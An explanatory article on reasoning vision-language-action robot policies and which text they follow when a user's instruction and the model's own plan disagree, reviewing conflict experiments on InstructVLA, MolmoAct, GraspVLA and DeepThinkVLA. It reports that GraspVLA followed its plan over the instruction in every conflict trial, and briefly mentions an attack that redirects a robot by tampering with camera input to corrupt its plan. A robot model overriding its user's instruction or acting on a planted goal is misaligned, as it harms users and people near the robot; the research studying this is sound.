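# When a robot's instruction and its own reasoning disagree: which one vision-language-action models follow

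## How a robot policy comes to hold an instruction and a plan that disagree

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a language instruction into motor commands for a robot. Some VLAs, called reasoning VLAs, generate intermediate reasoning before the robot moves, such as a few sentences about the scene, the next subtask, a box around an object, or a path for the gripper. The part of the reasoning that names what to do next is the plan, and it gives the robot a second source of direction besides the user's instruction. The plan and the instruction usually name the same goal, but they can disagree. For example, with an apple and an orange on the table, the user might say "pick up the apple" while the plan reads "reach for the orange", and the gripper can close on only one of them.

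*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the plain VLA, the earliest type, to RT-2, a model Google announced in July 2023. Its predecessor, PaLM-E, could take in a picture and produce an English command such as "move the blue block to the left", which a smaller model translated into motion. The RT-2 team dropped the smaller model and trained the large one to output the motion itself. The model receives the instruction and the current camera image, and outputs a short string of numbers that give a target position for the gripper, a rotation, and how far to open or close. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the model runs again with the same instruction. One simple task may take dozens of these cycles. The training data came from people who steered 13 robots through kitchen chores more than 130,000 times.

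Many newer VLAs generate a short sequence of motor commands at once, called an action chunk, before they take in another image. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a current Google DeepMind VLA that controls an entire humanoid. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can and carries it to the bin.

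In a plain VLA, the instruction is the only text about the goal. If the arm reaches for the orange after the instruction "pick up the apple", the model has mishandled the image or the instruction, because there is no plan that could have caused the error.

### The two-step form

A reasoning VLA splits the job. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, write it as two draws, with $O$ for the observation (mainly the camera images), $I$ for the instruction, $R$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the action:

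$$R \sim P(R \mid O, I)$$

$$a \sim P(a \mid R, O, I)$$

A reasoning VLA first generates its reasoning from the image and the instruction, then generates the action from that reasoning and the same image and instruction. A plain VLA generates the action directly from the image $O$ and the instruction $I$, as $a \sim P(a \mid O, I)$.

Both $R$ and $I$ are to the right of the bar in the second line, so the stage that produces motor commands may use either, and the formula gives neither priority. A policy (whatever maps observations to actions) could ignore its own reasoning, so that $P(a \mid R, O, I) = P(a \mid O, I)$, and it would go for the apple. Another could ignore the instruction once the reasoning exists, so that $P(a \mid R, O, I) = P(a \mid R, O)$, and it would go for the orange. Both policies fit the two-step form, as does any mixture of them.

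Ordinary test scores don't reveal which kind of policy one has. Summing over every plan the first step might produce turns the two steps back into a single policy:

$$P(a \mid O, I) = \sum_R P(a \mid R, O, I)\, P(R \mid O, I)$$

In *ARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) write the same expression as an integral. When the instruction is "pick up the apple", a decent planner rarely produces "reach for the orange", so that plan carries almost no weight in the integral. A policy can therefore score very well while its response to such a plan remains unknown.

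Training also leaves open what a robot will do when its instruction and plan disagree. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recipe, in which the loss is a weighted sum of a term for the reasoning text and a term for the actions. The examples are successful demonstrations with reasoning labels added afterwards. In a recording of someone picking up an apple, the instruction, the label and the motion all concern the apple, so the data never show what the arm should do when the instruction names an apple and the plan names an orange. Puthumanaillam and colleagues add that plans and subtask labels are often predictable from the image and instruction, so a network can fit the demonstrations while making little use of the plan. How it acts in a disagreement depends on whether it happened to learn to rely more on the instruction or the plan, which has to be found by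 running it.

### Forms and layouts

Step-by-step reasoning entered VLAs, by the account of Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, with a method called Embodied Chain-of-Thought. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took the design of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, and trained it to generate a fixed series of fields before the action:

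- the task, rephrased
- a plan, as a list of steps
- the subtask due now
- a small movement such as "move left"
- the pixel position of the gripper
- a name and a bounding box for each object in view

Existing networks, including object detectors and a large language model, generated all the training labels from a collection of robot recordings, without human labeling. The reasoning raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks with new objects, scenes, viewpoints and wordings.

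Later systems often keep only one of these ingredients or replace them all. *VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning in language with two visual forms. One consists of location codes for object boxes, the gripper's expected path and the place to touch; the other is a generated picture of the scene a few steps ahead. The model in *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) generates sentences that can name waypoints, the positions through which the gripper should pass. In a subtask, the orange appears as a word, but as a box it may be only four coordinates around the wrong fruit, and as a path it is a line that ends a hand's width from where it should. A person checking the robot would easily catch the word but might well miss the coordinates.

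Reasoning and action can be handled by one model or split between two. In the integrated layout, a single model generates the reasoning and then the actions, sometimes through an attached action head, so the instruction and the plan reach the action stage through shared layers. For example, DeepThinkVLA, described by Trinh and colleagues, has both texts in its context window when it produces an action chunk. In a variant that Gao and colleagues call implicit planning, the reasoning is only an extra training target and the model skips it when it runs, so it produces no plan that could contradict the user's instruction.

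In the hierarchical layout, a planner sends its output to a separate action model. In Gao and colleagues' version, the action model also receives the camera images, so it does not depend on the planner for its view of the table. Google DeepMind's robots combine the layouts. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes a planner that sends a VLA one instruction per step, and the VLA then generates its own reasoning before it acts. "Apple" could turn into "orange" in the planner's output or in the VLA's reasoning. The VLA's instruction in such a system is the planner's output, and where the planner passes on only a subtask, the user's own words never reach the action model.

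### Where the disagreement comes from

The most ordinary cause is a planner that misreads the scene. Zawalski and colleagues show a failed trial in which the task was to pick up a screwdriver, but the reasoning labelled a hammer as the screwdriver and the robot reached for the hammer. Someone who reads only the text of the reasoning can miss this kind of error, because the text correctly names the screwdriver. In the fruit example, the equivalent error would be a plan that reads "reach for the apple" with its box drawn around the orange.

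Plans also go out of date, because generating new reasoning at every step is slow. Embodied Chain-of-Thought generates about 350 tokens (word fragments or number codes) per step, while OpenVLA generates 7. To save time, Zawalski and colleagues kept the upper parts of the reasoning fixed for five steps at a time, which sped the robot up by 24%. They also ran two copies of the model, one updating the plan while the other acted on the latest version, which sped it up by 40%. Neither method lowered the success rate, though that comparison rests on 25 trials and on short tasks during which little changes.

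Other systems keep a plan for longer. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) describes a small VLA that generates its plan once, right after it receives the instruction, and uses it for the whole episode. At each action chunk, the model rewrites only a short note on the current phase, the gripper and the next movement. In a robot trial by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, a separate model updated the reasoning about once a second while the arm received 15 commands a second. Between updates, the policy uses the latest available reasoning, according to the *ARC* project page. If the fruits roll, or the user says "no, the apple" halfway through a reach, the next commands can still follow the old plan.

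A person editing the plan can make it disagree with the instruction, either deliberately or by mistake. Someone with access to one of the inputs can also tamper with that input so that the plan includes a goal the user never chose.

Wu and colleagues describe a related but separate failure, in which a robot's plan correctly calls for a can of soup but its gripper closes on the cream cheese. The instruction and the plan agree in this case, and the error occurs when the robot turns the plan into motion.

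### Correcting a robot by editing its reasoning

The idea that people could steer a robot by rewriting its reasoning goes back to the same 2024 work. Zawalski and colleagues picked three of their hardest tasks: putting a mushroom into a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up any object that is not yellow. Without help, the policy succeeded in 32% of trials. In a second run, a human operator could interrupt once per trial with a correction, such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner" or "release the mushroom now!". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to reflect the correction, and the policy continued from the new reasoning, which the experimenters held fixed for five steps. The success rate rose to 80%.

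Two VLAs that do not reason, OpenVLA and the much larger RT-2-X, also received one correction per trial, to test whether any hint would have helped as much as a correction to the reasoning. For these two, ChatGPT rewrote the instruction to include the correction. Both improved less than the reasoning policy did. This is decent evidence that reasoning is a good place to put a correction, but the comparison is not clean, because the three policies also differ in how they were built.

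The experiment is somewhat more important in the history of the subject than its measurements alone would suggest. The user's instruction was correct throughout, and the operator edited a faulty plan to match it. The two texts therefore agreed after the correction, so a policy that gives weight to both would improve. To test which text the policy follows when they disagree, the operator would have had to make a conflicting edit, such as telling the robot to take the orange when the instruction said apple.

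Zawalski and colleagues warned that the model could state a plan and then deviate from it, but added that in practice the reasoning and the actions often correlate strongly. However, a plan and a motion that both derive from the same image and instruction will tend to match even if neither affects the other. For these robots, faithfulness means that the actions depend on the content of the stated reasoning, which is a stronger condition than agreeing with it. Correcting a robot through its plan requires faithfulness, as does misdirecting it that way.

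### Which text should win, and how to test which one does

Robots should not always follow the instruction over their own reasoning, because many instructions are too vague to act on alone. In Parada's 2025 example, the instruction is "Sort my laundry by color", and the robot reasons that white clothes go in the white bin and everything else goes in the black one. In one of Zawalski and colleagues' trials, the instruction referred to "the leftmost object", which the robot's reasoning identified as a pink toy. On our fruit table, if the user had said "pick up the one I have to peel", then "reach for the orange" would be the correct reading, and a policy that ignored it would have only the instruction, which is harder to interpret.

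A plan can help most when the instruction is vague. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested π0.5, an existing VLA, in simulation with vague and specific versions of the same instructions. Training it to act on reasoning raised success from 15.2% to 45.1% on the vague versions and from 28.1% to 45.0% on the specific ones, so the extra detail no longer improved success. The gain can't all be attributed to the plan, since the policy also had further training and a separate model supplied the reasoning.

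A robot policy can fail to follow a clear instruction because of its wording. Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Rewriting each instruction once, using rules learned from such cases, raised the same policy's success rate on familiar tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%. A plan that restated "hot plate" as "stove" would presumably help for the same reason.

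In the hammer example, by contrast, the request for a screwdriver was clear and the reasoning introduced the error. But a plan can name a different object from the instruction without being wrong. If the orange sits on top of the apple, "reach for the orange" is a sensible first step towards picking up the apple, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues report robots that take such unstated preliminary steps. The same sentence can appear in a helpful plan or a harmful one, so telling them apart requires knowing the scene and the user's purpose.

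Which text a given policy does follow is at least something an experimenter can measure. In a conflict test, the experimenter makes the instruction and the intermediate reasoning name different goals and sees which one the robot pursues. Huang and colleagues do this by mixing two tasks, for example by keeping the reasoning that leads to an apple and changing the instruction to "pick knife". With the two fruits, the action stage would have to produce

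$$a \sim P(a \mid R_{\text{orange}}, O, I_{\text{apple}})$$

which is the very case that ordinary operation almost never supplies. Other experimenters leave the instruction alone and use substituted reasoning, text or coordinates put in place of what the policy generated before the action stage receives it.

The instruction's goal and the plan's goal each need their own success rate, because an arm that misses the apple may have gone to the orange or stalled halfway between them. Both fruits must also be within reach, or the image will determine the arm's choice regardless of the instruction or the plan.

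Many of the experiments use *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated benchmark of 130 manipulation tasks, each with a language instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Researchers mostly report results on four suites of ten tasks each (Goal, Spatial, Object and Long). The suites differ in how much the robot needs the instruction to know what to do.

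## Three manipulation policies given one task's instruction and another task's plan

Huang and colleagues tested three published reasoning VLAs, InstructVLA, MolmoAct and GraspVLA, to find out whether the plan affects the action stage at all, and whether the policy follows the plan or the instruction when they conflict. The test was groundwork for a security study, which shows in simulation and on a real arm that someone can redirect a robot by tampering with what its camera sees and so corrupting its plan. GraspVLA's results fit the abstract's claim that reasoning "strongly governs" the actions even when it does not match the instruction. InstructVLA and MolmoAct reached the plan's goal about as often as the instruction's, and in most trials they reached neither.

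### How the plan reaches the motor commands

*InstructVLA* (Yang, Li et al., 2025) starts from a small vision-language model, which takes in images and text and generates text. Given an instruction, the model first writes a short reply stating the robot's next action. Asked to pick a suitable tool for cleaning the table, it writes "I will select the sponge for cleaning." The model then processes 64 learned placeholder tokens, called action queries, which follow the reply and draw on the model's internal state. This produces a set of vectors called the latent action. A smaller network, the action expert, combines the latent action with its own encoding of the camera image to produce an action chunk.

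The action expert receives no text, so the instruction and the reply can affect the arm only through the action queries. Any competition between the two texts therefore happens inside the vision-language model. Huang and colleagues classify the design as hierarchical, although the same model writes the reply and produces the latent action.

InstructVLA first learned to act on the plain instructions that came with robot recordings, and it can still act without writing a reply. It learned to write replies in a second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the example replies with each recording's original instruction in view, because its annotations scored only 45% for correctness without it. This nearly guarantees that the instruction and the reply agree in the training data. Writing the reply improved performance by 36.1% on a benchmark of reworded and indirect requests, where the reply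 restates the request as a plain command. The reply adds little when the instruction is already plain, as in "pick apple".

Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct*, left words out of the plan altogether. (The model has since had a successor, *MolmoAct2* (2026).) MolmoAct generates three strings of tokens in a fixed order:

- 100 depth tokens, a coarse code for how far away the parts of the scene are
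- a trace, which is a line of one to five points on the camera image
- the motor command, with each dimension of the movement divided into 256 levels

The trace starts at the gripper's present position and ends where the gripper will be when the task is over, with up to three points spaced evenly in between. The depth tokens should be much the same whichever fruit the user wants, so only the trace can point to the wrong one. With $d$ for the depth tokens, $\tau$ for the trace and $a_k$ for the $k$-th number in the motor command, the last step is

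$$p(a \mid O, I, d, \tau) = \prod_k p(a_k \mid O, I, d, \tau, a_{<k})$$

The instruction $I$ is among the conditions for every number in the command, right next to the trace.

Lee and colleagues also showed that people can steer this robot by sketching a path. They gave it the ambiguous instruction "pick up the bowl" with a clean and a dirty bowl on the table, let the model predict a path to one of them, and had a user sketch a path to the other. The robot succeeded in 75% of 15 trials, 33 percentage points more than when participants redirected it in their own words. The instruction fit either bowl, so the test doesn't show whether the robot would follow a sketch that contradicted its instruction. It also doesn't show that the trace tokens control the arm, because the sketch is given to the model as part of the camera image. The model generates the command directly from that marked image,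 and it had 10.5 million training samples specifically for this mode.

In *GraspVLA*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that only grasps, using a very large synthetic dataset. Its vision-language model uses a front view and a side view to predict a box around the target object, then a grasp pose, which is the position and angle at which the gripper should close. An action expert then generates the action chunk while attending to the images, the instruction, the box and the pose. In principle, the action stage has as much access to the instruction as it does in the other two policies.

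### Hiding the instruction, then changing it

Both of Huang and colleagues' interventions let the policy generate its reasoning normally, from an instruction and the current image, and interfere only afterwards.

The first test masks the instruction before the action stage runs. The model has already used the instruction to write the plan, but the action stage can use only the plan and the image, as $P(a \mid R, O, \cdot)$. The masked tokens stay in the sequence, so the other tokens' positions don't change. If the robot still succeeds, the plan contained enough information to act on.

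The other intervention, which they call cross-sample shuffling, creates the conflict. One of their tasks happens to involve an apple and an orange, and a trial of it would go as follows:

1. The policy receives "pick orange" and the camera image, and generates a plan for the orange.
2. The experimenters keep that plan and change the instruction to "pick apple".
3. The action stage produces motor commands from the image, the orange plan and the apple instruction.
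4. The simulated robot carries out the commands, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle starts again with "pick orange".

Because the policy generates the plan itself at every cycle, the plan has its usual form and fits the current image. A plan typed by hand or copied from a recording might disrupt the action stage just by being unusual or out of date. Shuffling also keeps the plan in conflict with the instruction for the whole trial. If the arm drifts towards the apple, the next plan leads from there back to the orange. The drawback is that shuffling changes the entire plan, whereas the object-name swap that Trinh and colleagues use on DeepThinkVLA is a much smaller edit.

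Huang and colleagues built ten tasks to test InstructVLA and MolmoAct in SimplerEnv, a simulator modelled on real-robot datasets. Each task has two instructions, such as "pick carrot" and "pick eggplant". The scene contains the objects needed for both, plus at least one unrelated object, so a robot that grabs at random will sometimes pick up something neither instruction mentions. Five of the pairs involve picking something up, four involve putting something on a surface, and one involves moving a can next to another object.

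GraspVLA ran on ten tasks in LIBERO instead, because the released versions of the three models suit different simulators. Its pairs include a boxing glove and an apple, and every instruction is "pick up" followed by the name of an object.

### Where the robots went

The results below are averages over each policy's tasks. The path similarity column presumably shows how close each path is to the one the policy takes when it can read the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

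| | InstructVLA | MolmoAct | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the plan | Sentence | Depth tokens and drawn path | Box and grasp pose |
| Success without interference | 45.23% | 50.40% | 94.20% |
| Success with the instruction hidden | 39.95% | 17.35% | 92.60% |
| Path similarity with the instruction hidden | 0.3169 | 0.1805 | 0.3990 |
| Conflict: reached the reasoning's goal | 16.42% | 12.94% | 94.20% |
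| Conflict: reached the instruction's goal | 13.43% | 16.26% | 0.00% |
| Conflict: trajectory score | 0.0508 ± 0.2392 | 0.0520 ± 0.1964 | 0.5278 ± 0.1696 |

With the instruction hidden, GraspVLA kept 98% of its usual success and InstructVLA kept 88%, so GraspVLA's box with a grasp pose and InstructVLA's one-line reply are each nearly enough to act on. MolmoAct kept only 34%. Its trace shows the gripper's route but not where to close or let go, and the action stage may get that from the instruction. Masking the instruction could also have lowered its success, since the model was presumably never trained with hidden instructions.

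InstructVLA reached the reasoning's goal in 16.42% of the conflict trials and the instruction's goal in 13.43%. When the two texts agreed, it succeeded in 45.23% of trials, so success on the reasoning's task was 28.81 points lower under conflict. If no conflict trial counted for both goals, the robot reached one or the other in 29.85% of them, 15.38 points below its success rate when the texts agreed. Slightly more than half of the 28.81-point drop therefore came from additional trials in which the robot reached neither goal.

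MolmoAct's figures are nearly the reverse, with 16.26% success on the instruction's goal and 12.94% on the reasoning's. Combined success fell 21.20 points, from 50.40% to 29.20%. In both policies, the disagreement did more to make the robot fail than to send it to one particular object.

The small differences in opposite directions probably mean little. At these rates, it would take roughly 1,300 independent trials for a three-point gap to exceed two standard errors for InstructVLA, and roughly 1,050 for MolmoAct. The actual number needed is higher because trials that share ten tasks are not fully independent.

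InstructVLA's results also show why hiding the instruction is a poor substitute for a conflict test. The policy lost 5 points when the instruction was removed and 29 when it was replaced with one that contradicted the plan. Removal alone understates how much the instruction affects the action stage, because the policy can do without the instruction when the plan already contains everything in it, but a conflicting instruction can still change what the arm does.

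GraspVLA picked up the object inside the bounding box in its plan in 94.20% of trials, the same rate as without any conflict, and never picked up the object that the instruction named.

### The trajectory score

Success rates ignore the path of an arm that fails, and in these trials most arms failed. Huang and colleagues therefore also score the path itself:

$$\text{Score}(T) = \frac{\text{sim}(T, T_A) - \text{sim}(T, T_B)}{\text{sim}(T, T_A) + \text{sim}(T, T_B)}$$

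In the conflict test, $T$ is the path the robot took, $T_A$ is a reference path for the reasoning's task, and $T_B$ is a reference path for the instruction's task. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the timing of two paths to align them before comparing them, so a slow reach and a quick reach along the same route count as similar. The score ranges from −1, when the robot's path resembles only the instruction's reference path, to 1, when it resembles only the reasoning's. A path with a similarity of 0.6 to the reasoning's reference path and 0.2 to the instruction's would score (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5.

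Rearranging the formula shows that a path with score $s$ is $(1+s)/(1-s)$ times as similar to the reasoning's route as to the instruction's. That factor is 3.2 at GraspVLA's average of 0.5278 and 1.11 at the averages of InstructVLA and MolmoAct. GraspVLA's score is far from 1 even though the robot never followed the instruction. Two reaches that start from the same place and end on the same table have a lot in common, so a policy that always follows the plan may score only about 0.5. The other two policies score about a tenth of that.

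A score near zero is harder to interpret. An arm could score zero by passing midway between the fruits, with a similarity of 0.4 to each route, or by wandering off to the edge of the table, with a similarity of 0.05 to each. An average of zero could also come from a robot that reaches directly for the apple in half of its trials and for the orange in the other half. Huang and colleagues plot the scores for individual trials and find a roughly symmetric spread around zero for InstructVLA and MolmoAct, across tasks and object layouts, and a clear peak on the reasoning's side for GraspVLA. This rules out a consistent preference in the first two policies, but it doesn't show whether their movements partly matched both routes or matched neither.

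MolmoAct's average score leans very slightly towards the reasoning, while its success rate leans slightly towards the instruction. This is about what one would expect if the model followed neither one more than the other.

### How strongly the reasoning governs

The data support the claim that reasoning "strongly governs" action in these policies, if that means that a different plan changes what the robot does. When InstructVLA was given a plan for the wrong task, its success rate on the instructed task fell from 45.23% to 13.43%, a loss of 31.80 points. MolmoAct's fell by 34.14 points. In both policies, the plan affects the action rather than just describing a decision already made from the image and the instruction.

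When the instruction was for the wrong task, success on the task in the reasoning fell by 28.81 points for InstructVLA and 37.46 for MolmoAct. If a loss of about 30 points shows that the plan strongly governs the robot, then the instruction does too.

The more natural reading, that the robot does what its plan describes, fits GraspVLA. But InstructVLA followed the plan in about one conflict trial in six, and MolmoAct in about one in eight. Huang and colleagues describe these results more accurately in the body of the paper than in the abstract. In the body, they describe a "competition mechanism" between instruction and reasoning, and they conclude from the near-zero scores that the two have roughly comparable influence in InstructVLA and MolmoAct.

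Even "comparable influence" may overstate the result, because it implies that both signals work and are evenly matched. In the trials that reached neither goal, the action stage might blend the two targets and send the gripper between them. It might also switch targets from one cycle to the next, so that the arm never finishes a reach. Or the combination of an apple instruction and an orange plan might be so unlike the training data that the commands are poor for either target. In that case, the loss in performance would measure how badly the policy handles unfamiliar input and would reveal little about which text it follows.

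A useful control would be a plan for an object that isn't on the table. If success on the instruction's task fell just as far, most of the damage would come from the mismatch itself. Results in *CoTinyVLA* hint at this, since replacing the plan with either an empty or a contradictory one lowers success by 40 to 45 points. An empty plan contains no rival goal, so success can fall that far without the robot following one.

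A person who corrected GraspVLA's plan by changing its box would very likely redirect the arm. With InstructVLA or MolmoAct, a corrected plan that disagreed with the instruction would more often stop the robot from doing anything useful, so it would be safer to change the instruction and the plan together.

### Why GraspVLA might differ

The experiment does not establish why GraspVLA behaves so differently, but its design suggests an explanation. All of GraspVLA's test instructions ask for the same action and differ only in the object. The box already identifies the object and its location in the image, and the grasp pose specifies how to grip it, so the instruction adds nothing the action expert needs. If the training instructions also differed only in the object, the network could have learned to ignore them once it had the plan without losing accuracy.

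MolmoAct's trace leaves more of the task unspecified. Its intermediate points are spaced evenly in time, so none has to fall on the apple, and its last point marks where the gripper finishes, which may be well above the table with the apple already in its grip. The model also has to pick, place and move objects, and the same line can fit more than one of these actions. The instruction was therefore still useful to the action stage, even though the traces in the training data came from the gripper's actual later positions and predicted the motion very well.

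InstructVLA differs in that its reply, "I will pick up the apple", contains everything in the instruction "pick apple", including the verb. But the reply has the same form as the instruction and gives the action queries little new information. The model had also learned to act on plain instructions before replies were added, so it would not be surprising if it drew on both the instruction and the reply. The type of action stage probably doesn't explain the difference, since InstructVLA and GraspVLA both generate motion by flow matching, which refines random numbers into an action chunk over several steps.

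All of this is inferred from three policies that differ in many ways at once. GraspVLA was tested in a different simulator with different objects, and it succeeded about twice as often as the others when the instruction and plan matched. A policy that fails half its trials even when they match may be so fragile that any disturbance ruins its reach, whatever form its plan takes. Scoring SimplerEnv's five picking tasks separately from the placing and moving tasks would help a little, because the picking instructions share a verb and differ only in the object. A better test would be to teach GraspVLA a second verb, such as "push", and repeat the shuffling. If the explanation is right, the instruction should regain some control over what the arm does to the object, while the box still determines which object the arm acts on.

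## Swapping object names in the instruction or in the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA

The shuffling experiment gave each policy an entire plan for another task. Trinh and colleagues changed only the names of objects when they tested a policy called DeepThinkVLA, editing the instruction in some trials and the reasoning in others. They also paired a wrong instruction with correct reasoning, the case that matters most to someone supervising a robot. A wrong instruction lowered the success rate by 85.8 percentage points, and correct reasoning restored 47.8 of those points. Wrong reasoning under a correct instruction lowered the rate by 20.8 points. DeepThinkVLA's actions depend on both texts, whereas GraspVLA never reached the instruction's goal when its plan was for a different one.

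### How DeepThinkVLA turns two texts into motion

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters, from the public weights of π0-FAST, a VLA that does not reason. Its backbone is the vision-language model PaliGemma. In each cycle, DeepThinkVLA takes in the camera image and the instruction and generates a short paragraph of reasoning, one token at a time. It then generates an action chunk of ten motor commands. Each command has seven numbers, six for the arm's movement and one for the gripper, and the model produces all 70 numbers at once. After the robot has carried out the ten commands, the model takes in a new image and generates new reasoning from scratch.

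For the instruction "turn on the stove", the reasoning gives the positions of the stove, its knob and the robot arm, and ends with "Turn the knob on the stove."

The model generates an action chunk of 70 numbers, each of which can depend on the image, the instruction, all of the reasoning and the other 69 numbers.

In the first of two training stages, the model learned from human demonstrations with reasoning attached. The LIBERO demonstrations had no reasoning, so Yin and colleagues used a large vision-language model to write it for the moments when the gripper opened or closed. They then trained a smaller model on those annotations to fill in the frames between, for a total of 273,465 annotated frames. The instruction and the reasoning rarely if ever conflict in this data, as in InstructVLA's, because the large model was given the instruction when it wrote the reasoning.

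The second stage was reinforcement learning in simulation. The model attempted each task several times, and every attempt earned a reward for reaching the goal plus a small one for keeping the reasoning in the right format. With $r_i$ for the reward of attempt $i$, the training signal is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every reasoning and action token in an attempt receives the same $A_i$. Training therefore makes both the reasoning and the actions more likely in attempts that score above their group's average. The reward does not measure whether the reasoning is true or whether the motion matches it.

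Yin and colleagues argue that this second stage is what makes the reasoning affect the actions. Their main evidence is a test with simulated limits on the arm's joints, which force the robot to find new movements for familiar tasks. The limits lowered the model's success rate by 32.0 points before reinforcement learning and by 24.4 points afterwards. Under these limits, hiding the reasoning from the model trained with reinforcement learning lowered its success rate further, from 72.6% to 68.8%. But hiding it from the earlier model lowered success slightly more, from 64.8% to 60.5%. Reinforcement learning made the model more robust, but these figures don't show that it made the actions depend more on the reasoning.

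Without the joint limits, the final model's success hardly depends on its reasoning. On LIBERO's Goal suite, it succeeded in 96.4% of trials with the reasoning and 96.0% with it hidden. InstructVLA's results showed that this kind of comparison is weak evidence of whether a model follows its instruction or its reasoning when the two conflict.

### One edit, four conditions

Trinh and colleagues swap object names using a pool of 29 names from the four LIBERO suites. A program finds these names in a text and replaces each with another drawn at random from the pool, using the same replacement wherever the name recurs. The instruction "turn on the stove" can become "turn on the cream cheese box". If the program edits the reasoning instead, the robot's paragraph may describe a knob on the cream cheese that the arm should rotate. The text stays fluent and keeps its structure, even when its content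 is odd.

They chose to swap object names because that edit works on both the instruction and the reasoning. Reordering sentences, for example, can't change a one-sentence instruction. In earlier experiments, the swap had also done more damage than the other reasoning edits they compared it with.

The main experiment uses LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene with a stove, a cabinet, a bowl, a plate, cream cheese, a wine bottle and a rack. Each condition has 600 trials, 60 per task, and each trial lasts at most 300 steps. In every condition, a trial counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal that the instruction named before any swap.

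| Instruction | Reasoning | Original goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Generated from the intact instruction | 97.3% |
| Intact | Generated from the intact instruction, then swapped | 76.5% |
| Swapped | Generated from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Swapped | Generated from the intact instruction, then supplied | 59.3% |

When the instruction is swapped and the policy reasons from it, both the instruction and the reasoning are wrong. The policy then succeeds 11.5% of the time, close to what a robot would achieve with no instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a different VLA on LIBERO with the instructions hidden, and it succeeded 9.8% of the time on this suite, about the rate expected from guessing among ten tasks.

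The condition with supplied reasoning takes two runs of the model per cycle. The first run sees the current image and the correct instruction, and writes the reasoning. The experimenters then place that reasoning next to the swapped instruction, and the model generates the action chunk from the two together. With $I$ for the correct instruction and $I'$ for the swapped one, the two conditions with a wrong instruction are

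$$R \sim P(R \mid O, I'), \quad a \sim P(a \mid R, O, I')$$

$$R \sim P(R \mid O, I), \quad a \sim P(a \mid R, O, I')$$

In both lines, the action stage receives exactly the same wrong instruction, the objects start in the same places, and the model takes in a new image equally often. Only the instruction used to generate the reasoning differs. If the action stage ignored the reasoning, or if the reasoning only described what the camera shows, the two success rates would be the same. The model can't infer the goal from the image, because all ten tasks begin from the same scene. Only the supplied reasoning still contains the original goal, so the gain must come from it.

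When the policy reasons from a swapped instruction, both the instruction and the reasoning change, so comparing these trials with the intact ones would not separate the effects of the two texts.

### How much correct reasoning restored

Supplying correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 points, with a 95% interval from 31.7 to 63.8. This was the only comparison Trinh and colleagues had committed in advance to testing. They treated each of the ten tasks as one observation, and all ten improved. If the reasoning had no effect, each task would be as likely to get worse as to get better, and the chance of ten improvements would be 1 in 1,024. The interval comes from resampling the ten tasks, and with so few tasks this method tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

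The size of the gain varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Recovery in points | Swapped instruction | Swapped instruction, correct reasoning | Swapped reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | 86.7 | 3.3% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 75.0 | 10.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Put the bowl on top of the cabinet | 71.7 | 0.0% | 71.7% | 98.3% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 63.3 | 30.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
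| Open the middle drawer of the cabinet | 51.7 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 51.7 | 10.0% | 61.7% | 86.7% |
| Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet | 30.0 | 0.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 20.0 | 13.3% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 18.3 | 48.3% | 66.7% | 78.3% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 10.0 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

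With a wrong instruction and correct reasoning, the robot turned on the stove in 90% of trials but put the wine bottle on the rack in only 10%. Success on both wine bottle tasks was low in this condition and also fell sharply when the reasoning was swapped. These were also the two tasks on which the robot did worst with both texts intact (91.7% and 93.3%). The reason is unclear, but perhaps the bottle is hard to handle, so any disturbance ruins the attempt.

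Chance may also explain some of the spread. The program swapped each instruction only once per set of 20 trials, so each task has just three wrong instructions, and the whole experiment has 30. The pool of replacements also contains near-synonyms, so "bowl" can become "black bowl", which would be harmless. With so few swaps, one harmless or especially confusing replacement could change a task's figures a lot. The robot still put the bowl on the plate in 48.3% of trials with a swapped instruction, and it would help to know what those three instructions were.

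### The prediction that failed

Before running the trials with supplied reasoning, Trinh and colleagues wrote down their hypothesis that the reasoning, not the instruction, determines which object the robot acts on. They predicted that correct reasoning would make up for nearly all the harm done by a wrong instruction, leaving a loss of only 5 to 15 points. The remaining loss was 38.0 points, with an upper bound of 51.2. Correct reasoning restored about 56% of the points lost to the wrong instruction.

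They had also decided beforehand how to interpret each possible outcome. The hypothesis would be false if the remaining loss was as large as the 20.8 points lost when the reasoning was swapped. The remaining loss was nearly twice that. Without the written prediction, they could easily have presented a 47.8-point recovery on all ten tasks as proof that the reasoning controls the robot almost by itself.

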